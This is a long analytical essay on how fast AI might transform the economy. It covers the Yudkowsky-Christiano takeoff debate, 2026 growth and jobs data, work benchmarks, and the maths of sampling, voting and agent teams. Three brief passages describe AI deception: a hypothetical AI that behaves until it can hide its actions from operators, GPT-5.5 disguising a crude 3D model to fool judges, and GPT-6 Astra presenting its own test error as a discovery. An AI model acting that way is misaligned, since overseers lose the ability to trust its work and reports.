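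Yudkowsky expected law and habit to limit much of the effect of weaker AI. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the long wait is for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly matter. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most of them have nothing to do with language. He therefore expected world output to stay on its usual path until some AI became powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. He suggested that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and destroy the world before regulators approved the car for sale.

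Christiano replied that there is plenty to build besides vaccines and houses, including factories, solar panels, robots, chips and power lines. Some countries might refuse to allow it, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that governments can all make the same choice without coordinating, as the whole developed world does in rejecting open borders. By the end of the chat, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect a new model to suddenly earn huge sums, even if one could suddenly end the world. Their disagreement about economic growth is therefore partly about bureaucracy, and could continue even if they agreed completely about AI.

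### Just below and just above one

Yudkowsky's other reason is that the decisive abilities may arrive together, once a system crosses a threshold. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Over ten thousand rounds, a reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold at a factor of 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001, so a tiny difference between two reactors can determine whether they work.

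AI that improves AI might behave in the same way. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out unless human researchers keep it going. If the average is slightly more than one, the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky also believes there is a "real core of generality", a compact set of mental abilities that lets a mind learn nearly any subject. The first AI to acquire it would become good at many things at once.

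Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. If the final system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the takeoff would have started with that one. He imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. Progress would be extremely fast, but AI would not jump suddenly from useless to decisive.

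Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule, but writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he would be "pretty persuaded" if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in nuclear weapons. His reply seems fair. Nuclear weapons prove that a technology can have a threshold, but not that AI has one. Physicists can calculate where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, and nobody has found a comparable formula for AI.

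Some thresholds could come from an AI's circumstances. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It would probably get caught if it misbehaved, so it has reason to behave. A small gain in skill could make it sure of hiding everything, and it may then act completely differently. Until then, its operators would also underestimate what it could do.

The two men also disagree about where the decisive system would come from. Christiano expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on the relevant technology by then, which would leave few big, cheap improvements to find. He attributes the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Yudkowsky thinks big advances often come from a neglected part of a busy field. When the Wright brothers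 built the Flyer, plenty of people were spending money on ways to travel, but few on anything similar. Companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI research and miss the approach that turns out to matter.

### What a million copies would lack

If Yudkowsky is right about thresholds, we can't learn much about when AI will change the world by counting copies of a model. Suppose a problem needs one key idea, and each copy has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of finding it. About ten of a million copies will find it. But if the model lacks an ability that the idea requires, each copy's chance is zero, and no number of copies will find it. In Yudkowsky's example, chimpanzees have not built spaceships that get even a tenth of the way to the Moon, and having more chimpanzees would not change that.

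On this view, numbers become important after the jump. Yudkowsky points out that once developers have a working artificial brain, they can build one a hundred times larger with a hundred times as many chips, and can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The data centres that had been running millions of weaker copies would be available to do both. Finnveden's arithmetic would then help explain why the jump was so large, even if the weaker copies had achieved little.

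It is hard to tell a missing ability from a rare one. A thousand failed attempts look the same whether the chance of success is zero or one in 100,000. Developers can also combine a model with tools, or train it further on what its successful copies did, so an ability that one copy lacks today could appear before anyone discovers a core of generality.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is human evolution. Astral Codex Ten notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons. The first step made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Evolution selected human brains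 for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet they can also design nuclear power plants.

Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for doing science, so it didn't favor a small change that might have made them far better at science. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it finally does. A company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople at the start, and its sales would have grown more steadily.

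Yudkowsky thinks this explains why chimpanzees were useless but gives no reason to expect AI of intermediate ability to be useful. Evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape, so some small design change must bring many abilities with it, whatever the designer was aiming for.

Much depends on whether developers will find such changes early. A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argued that developers needn't be especially clever to do so, because even evolution would make steady progress in usefulness if it selected for usefulness at every step. This argument is strong when each change helps a little by itself, but weaker if several changes do nothing until all of them are in place.

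Culture could also explain the human jump, since people began to pass on what they had learned and each generation no longer had to start from almost nothing. AI developers may have no comparable gain to make. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* observes that developers train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If each model takes ten times as much computation as its predecessor, reusing all the computation from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

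After the debate, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought the chimpanzee example should not carry too much weight. It is a single case, and evolution differs greatly from AI development. The example does show that a small change in a brain can have enormous consequences, which is enough to keep Yudkowsky's forecast possible but not to make it the most likely one.

### World growth of about 3%

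The world is far from passing Christiano's test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects world output to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). At 3.2% a year, output would take 22 years to double.

AI is already helping global growth, mostly because companies are spending so much to build it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and credits AI investment with keeping it above 3% despite a war in the Middle East (The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, 2026). The IMF says this spending has come before any widespread improvement in productivity (Mint, *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*, 2026). Christiano predicted an investment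 boom, with companies bidding up the price of chips and the materials for making them. But he also expected weaker AI to produce enough to lift world output, which has not happened yet.

AI ability has risen much as he said it would. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Codex, OpenAI's programming model, was useful at all. By 2025 GPT-5 could do some hour-long programming tasks for a few dollars. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though agents still failed at open-ended AI research. Many models came between Codex and Claude, and people paid to use most of them.

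Yudkowsky can point out that these systems are astonishing and the growth figures still look ordinary, as he predicted. He also never ruled out the steps. In 2021 he said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that a view compatible with every outcome deserves no credit for any of them. He has a point, and the gradual rise in ability supports his side more than Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that AI has not yet reached. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200, which also takes a year, changes everything.

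Ordinary economic growth is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it first appears, because a small industry can grow very fast for years before it noticeably raises world output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part is 1% of output and the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total output rises from 100 to 105, 114, 135 and then 192, and the economy passes Christiano's test with about two months to spare. If the AI part quadruples every year, total output rises from 100 to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. Output more than doubles in the fourth year after growing by less than 80% over the previous four, so the economy fails the test, even though the AI part grew at a steady rate in both cases.

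Some forecasters argue that short timelines imply a fast takeoff on Christiano's definition. If broadly superhuman AI arrives within a few years and soon doubles world output in a single year, weaker AI will not have had time to double it in four. If the OECD's forecasts hold through 2028, output would have to grow about 37% a year in both 2029 and 2030 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2030. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what Christiano would conclude if "all hell" broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that his prediction would have been wrong if that meant AI rebuilding the solar system rather than a world that merely felt crazy.

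He could be right about the technology and still fail his own test. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Many intermediate systems would appear on that schedule, but firms and governments would have very little time to use each one before the next arrived.

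In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that could settle the matter early. Christiano suggested a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast if it clearly came from widespread AI. They could not find an equivalent early sign that would favour Yudkowsky, because he expected the core of generality to appear only shortly before the end of the world. The IMF expects Taiwan, a major supplier of AI hardware, to grow by 10.7% in 2026, but the world economy is growing at about a third of the rate in Christiano's proposed bet.

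## The case that weaker AI will change work slowly

Yudkowsky expected laws and habits to hold weaker AI back until some system became strong enough to act without permission. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect laws and habits to slow AI down, but they don't think a sudden takeoff will end the delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. If they are right, cheap AI labour will also take decades to transform the economy, however many copies of an AI a data centre can run.

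### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns a method into a product that is useful to, for example, a hospital or a law firm. Adoption happens when people start using the product and change how they work to benefit from it. Computing power mostly speeds up invention, while application and adoption depend on organisations, regulators and safety tests. Their argument is therefore meant to hold even if AI research becomes arbitrarily fast.

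Their main precedent is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but had done little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently, and each industry had to experiment to find what worked.

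Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly reflected the doctor's own diagnosis. Running a million copies would not have helped, because they would all have had the same fault. After a failure like this, hospitals have good reason to test similar tools slowly.

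The essay also answers the point that copies of a model can all acquire a new skill within hours. Somebody has to teach the model the skill first, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep AI companies from seeing much of what is. AI may therefore have to learn the work of each industry, and sometimes of each firm, separately and in conditions where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times.

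Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to things machines can't do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and supervising them. On this view, AI could automate every task people do today without making human labour unnecessary.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula, which engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow parts of a job matter. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one day, the untouched part still takes 1 − s of a day and the accelerated part takes s/k. The job as a whole therefore goes

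1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast.

Say an analyst spends ten hours on a report, eight of them reading, calculating and drafting, and two talking to the client and getting the manager's approval, so s is 0.8. If AI does the eight hours of desk work ten times as fast, that work takes 48 minutes. The whole report then takes 2.8 hours, and the analyst works about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if a million copies of the AI did the desk work instantly, the report would still take two hours, so the analyst can work at most five times as fast.

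The same formula also gives some support to people who expect rapid change. If AI learns to handle nine of the ten hours, a tenfold speed-up on those nine cuts the report to 1.9 hours, or 5.3 times as fast. Unlimited speed on only eight hours would still leave two hours of work. If AI can handle 99% of the job, the maximum overall speed-up rises from five times to a hundred. Widening what AI can do therefore matters more than making it faster, and most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few human tasks.

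Checking the AI's writing reduces the gain. If the analyst needs an hour for this, the task still takes three hours even with instant desk work, and the maximum speedup falls from 5 times to 3.3 times.

The formula's main weakness is that it leaves out changes to the steps of the job. A firm might decide, for example, that routine reports don't need the manager's approval. This would be a small version of what factory owners did when they rearranged their buildings, and it could speed up the work more than a better model would. But someone has to think of the change, and the manager has to agree to it.

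### Workers who need no schooling

People who expect faster change point out that no human workforce has ever grown the way a digital one can. A company can add digital workers as fast as it can buy or rent chips, and their number also rises whenever models get cheaper to run. When a new model can do a task that earlier ones couldn't, data centres with spare capacity can start supplying that labour almost at once.

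Epoch AI has already reorganised a small part of its work around AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on the organisation's own work. The researchers had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The change didn't take decades, though an institute full of people who study AI is about the easiest place to introduce it.

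Digital workers can multiply quickly, but the economy has changed little so far, possibly because there are still too few of them, as Epoch AI's count suggested. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that, on tasks models can already do, half an hour on an H100 chip does as much as an hour of expert work. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them had run AI models around the clock, they would have supplied the labour of 8 million people at any moment, less than 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

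Milkweed expects the shortage of computing power to end soon. If the cost of running models keeps falling tenfold a year, there will be enough for 10% of the world's knowledge work in 2026 and for all of it in 2027. That schedule is probably too fast. It relies on the price of GPT-4-level output, which fell from about $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in under two years. But firms that want to automate difficult work need the newest models, which have not become cheaper per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, five times the price of GPT-5, although a better model may need fewer tokens to finish a job.

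Slow economic growth could mean that firms are slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or that the shortage has so far left them little AI labour to use.

### Use at work has spread faster than its effects

According to the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of US business establishments now use AI, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading of the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Older figures are not directly comparable because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function. Lichtenberg writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use AI within six months, but this is more likely to be the expected total, because six months ago firms predicted a total of only 22.7% for today.

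More employees than businesses report using AI, partly because large employers are further ahead in adopting it. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. A year earlier the figures were 45% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, which used a web survey of 23,068 employed adults on Gallup's nationally representative panel. Daily use therefore grew by more than half in a year, but from a low base.

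This spread is fast by historical standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore how much people use each technology, and that computers were expensive while chatbots can be free. In August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

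AI affects whole organisations much less than it affects individual tasks. When half of US employees were using AI at work, Gallup found that only a small share strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, even a tiny one, was flat at 37%.

Use of electricity also rose while profits stayed flat before the factories were rebuilt. But we would expect the same pattern if AI still can't finish enough of each job to save much money. The surveys don't distinguish between these explanations.

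### Employment in exposed jobs

The largest recent survey on AI and jobs finds little sign of mass job losses. The OECD questioned more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, as Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports. Over the past year, 11% of the firms that use AI reduced their staff, compared with 12% of those that don't, and 39% of the firms that use AI increased it. Of the firms that cut staff, 9% said AI played an important part and another 24% called it a minor factor. These are simple comparisons, and firms that were growing anyway may have been more likely to buy AI.

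The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI takes about 25,000 jobs a month off US payroll growth by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by making workers more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month would come to 192,000 in a year, or roughly 0.1% of US payroll jobs. The bank's model gave a smaller loss of about 11,000 for June 2026.

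Across occupations in the US, Canada and France, exposure to AI is associated with a small reduction in job growth, of 0.1 percentage points a year for every 10% of an occupation's work that is exposed. Some occupations differ sharply from this average. US call centres employ 39% fewer people than their earlier trend implied, according to Goldman research described by Infobae. Goldman also sees weakness in marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs.

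Young workers seem to be harmed more than others. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab see no mass displacement across the economy, but they find an employment gap among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which they attribute mainly to reduced hiring, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. In the OECD survey, 47% of the employers who gave AI some role in their staff cuts said that inexperienced employees suffered more, and 9% said the opposite. The first group makes up just 1.7% of all firms that use AI.

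UA.News also describes a Goldman study of more than 15,000 US workers who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. The underlying survey had no question about whether AI was to blame, so the bank scored each worker on how exposed the occupation was to AI, how much the industry used it, and whether the employer had eliminated the position. It counted the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. From 2025, these workers searched for work about a month longer than the others and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The groups did not differ significantly before 2023, which makes it more plausible that AI is responsible. Goldman's economist says the effects are about as large as in earlier waves of technological change, which fits the "normal technology" view well.

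Layoff announcements are a poorer guide. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts for which employers cited AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). Changes in AI's abilities don't explain these swings. The count depends on what employers choose to say, and it leaves out jobs they never advertise.

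So far, AI may have created more visible work than it has destroyed. Goldman estimates that data centres have added 319,000 US construction jobs above trend since 2022, though these jobs will end when the construction is finished.

The calm may not last, because firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over ten years, and a recession could bring much of that forward. This would be faster than electrification but still slow compared with Milkweed's schedule.

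### Tests on whole paid projects

Employment figures reflect both what AI can do and what firms have done with it. Tests on paid work measure what AI can do more directly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the paid professional delivered.

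When the test came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had up to 24 hours and a budget of $150 per project. Despite this rapid progress, the model still failed on about five projects out of six.

Scores are much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, and experts compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model did at least as well as the human 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By the following spring, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. However, GPT-5.5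 scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

Part of the gap arises because the freelance projects involve a lot of 3D models, video and audio. GDPval's tasks are also easier because they supply all the context at the start. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models seemed to do less well in occupations where people have to build relationships or work out what a client really wants. Even the freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that a high score on either test would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession.

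On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate is no lower on projects that take humans longer. AI may finish in minutes an illustration job that would take a human hours, then fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Lacking even one minor skill can keep it from completing a project.

Checking the work is also a bottleneck here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human judges, but the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had disguised a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current agents are bad at operating 3D software.

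When Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work, the best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that the organisation applies to its staff. But Hong and colleagues count all of those tasks as failed, because a manager would have rejected or returned the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models. Newer systems also fall short, as none of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the employee standard.

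### Telling slow firms from incomplete AI

These results make the slow economic effects less surprising, but they also make those effects weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI gets two-thirds of a task right and a person has to find and fix the rest, even a perfectly flexible firm would save little. Their view can be properly tested only in jobs where AI can do nearly everything.

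Suppose two insurance companies start using the same AI, which can handle almost every customer call. One redesigns its claims process around the AI, and the other gives it to existing staff without changing the process. If cheap AI labour is enough to change work quickly, both companies should soon need far fewer people per call. If companies must also reorganise, only the first should change much, and the second might take many years to catch up. New companies complicate the comparison because they have no old routines to change and could take customers from slower rivals.

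Call centres are the closest thing to such a test today. A 39% shortfall is hard to reconcile with the idea that every industry needs decades to change. But the figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show whether the jobs disappeared mainly at firms that had reorganised, and other causes, such as moving work abroad, may have contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs. They regard these as exceptions, and it is worth tracking how many there are.

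Graphic design could be the next case. If AI begins to pass nearly all the design projects in the Remote Labor Index and designers' employment stays close to its trend for another five years, the slow view will look right. If employment instead falls sharply within a year or two, including at firms that have changed little else, then missing abilities were limiting AI's effect on work more than slow organisations were.

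## Whether numbers can make up for lack of skill

An AI that fails most freelance projects could still be very useful if many attempts together produced one good result. Finnveden's argument assumes this often works. Simple formulas give upper limits on what repeated attempts, voting, splitting a task and longer thinking could each achieve, and experiments show how far real models fall short of those limits.

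### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of repairing a fault in a program. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to repair a program has a 2% chance of working, 200 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of producing at least one working repair. About four of the 200 repairs will work, and the programmer can easily find one by running a test that only a working repair can pass. If there is no way to check the repairs, one picked at random still has only a 2% chance of working.

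In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each bug, and 56% with 250 attempts, using the projects' own tests to check the fixes. The best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Repeated attempts by the weaker model also cost less than single attempts by a stronger one. Five attempts per bug by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

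The formula predicts an even bigger gain. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of repair, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. The real figure is much lower because 15.9% is an average across easy faults and nearly impossible ones. A model with a 4% chance on half of its problems and no chance on the rest also averages 2%, but 200 attempts will solve only half of the problems.

Brown and colleagues gave eight small Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems, and none solved any. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

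In the same experiments, extra attempts helped much less without a checker. Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 98.4% of a set of mathematical word problems when given 10,000 attempts per problem. But when Brown and colleagues selected the most common answer, or used another model's scores to choose one, they got only about 41% of the problems right, barely more than with 100 attempts.

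Even a fairly good checker can fail when right answers are rare, so a weaker model needs a more accurate checker. Suppose a test passes every good repair but also wrongly passes 1% of bad ones. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, 10,000 attempts will produce 200 good repairs. The test will pass those and 98 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the repairs that pass will work. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the test will pass one good repair and about 100 bad ones.

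### Voting

When there is no checker, the obvious substitute is to let the copies vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this makes a group wiser than its members. If n voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability p, the probability of a right majority is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k that is more than half of n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a single voter would do much better.

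Voting selects the answer a model gives most often. When a question has two possible answers, voting can make a slightly reliable model very reliable, but it doesn't help a model that usually gets the question wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority, but it must still be more common than any wrong one.

All of this assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model do not, because they share the same blind spots.

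Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two voters' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make them together. For n independent voters, the share who are right has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger. The vote is then only as steady as one among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters, a formula that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives for repeated answers from an AI model. With a correlation of 0.3, 101 voters count as 101/31, or about three. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A million copies would still count as about three.

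Suppose each copy of an AI system is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 20% of the time on questions that contain a trap, and that a third of the questions contain one. Each copy is then right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is one-third. A majority vote among 101 copies gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong, so it scores 67%, compared with 98% if the copies' errors were independent.

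Other kinds of correlation do less harm. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who sometimes all copy the same opinion and otherwise decide independently. If they copy 30% of the time, the correlation is again 0.3, but the majority of 101 voters is right about 87% of the time. The effective number is therefore a warning about shared mistakes, but it can't by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

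Using different models instead of copies of one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so combining different models may help less as models improve.

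Smaller studies found the same thing in practical work. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on how to classify software. Their correlation was about 0.52, which made them worth about 1.6 independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth two independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model knew the answer, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

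### Splitting a task into small steps

Long tasks are hard for an unreliable worker because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a task has s steps and each goes right with probability p, the whole task goes right with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 tries.

Voting on each step makes a long task more likely to succeed. If three copies try a step independently and the majority answer is used, the step goes right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is each copy's chance of getting it right. When p is 99%, that probability is 99.97%, so all 100 steps succeed 97% of the time, compared with 37% without voting. This takes about three times the computation.

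In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used repeated answers from a small, cheap model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution became unreliable beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1 mini for one move at a time, and collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake.

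If a step needs a lead of k votes and has only one tempting wrong answer, the vote goes right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the winning answer at each step must lead by three votes, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is 36%. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

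This worked partly because the errors were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the main run, they threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because the model tended to make the same mistakes in those. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The success is narrow. The model received a written strategy and only had to carry it out, and Meyerson and colleagues point out that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. They distinguish execution from insight and leave insight mostly to later work. The method also relies on counting how many copies of the model give exactly the same answer at each step. This works for deciding where to move a disk, but not for writing the next chapter of a novel, because each copy would write different text.

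### Longer thinking by one copy

A copy that works for longer can build on what it has already found and go back to fix its mistakes. Suppose it gets a share e of its steps wrong but later notices and repairs a share c of those errors. A task with s steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))ˢ.

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, it succeeds 90% of the time. This gain depends on the model's ability to recognise an error, which is a kind of skill.

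Some of this work can't be divided among copies. If a solution requires a chain of ten million tokens, each depending on the ones before it, a copy writing 50 tokens per second takes more than two days to produce it, however many other copies are running.

Longer thinking helped an OpenAI model reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Hsu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours gave "surprising gains".

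Agents can also make less progress as a session gets longer. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had single agents rebuild existing programs from scratch for 8 to 12 hours. They then either let the same session continue or handed its code to a new session with an empty memory every three hours. The new sessions made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons. In one, the old session spent an hour on a single unfinished feature and six hours later still passed the same tests. The new sessions reread the manual, tried a wider range of inputs and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the two approaches had similar final results.

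### Teams of agents

Companies now combine these methods by letting agents divide a project and check each other's work. Whether this helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and test, with the same total computing budget for each. On financial research, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent 35%, because team members could research different sources at once. On a planning test in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 57% and the teams between 17% and 35%.

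The planning records show why. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do. The messages between them used up tokens that a single agent would have spent on the problem.

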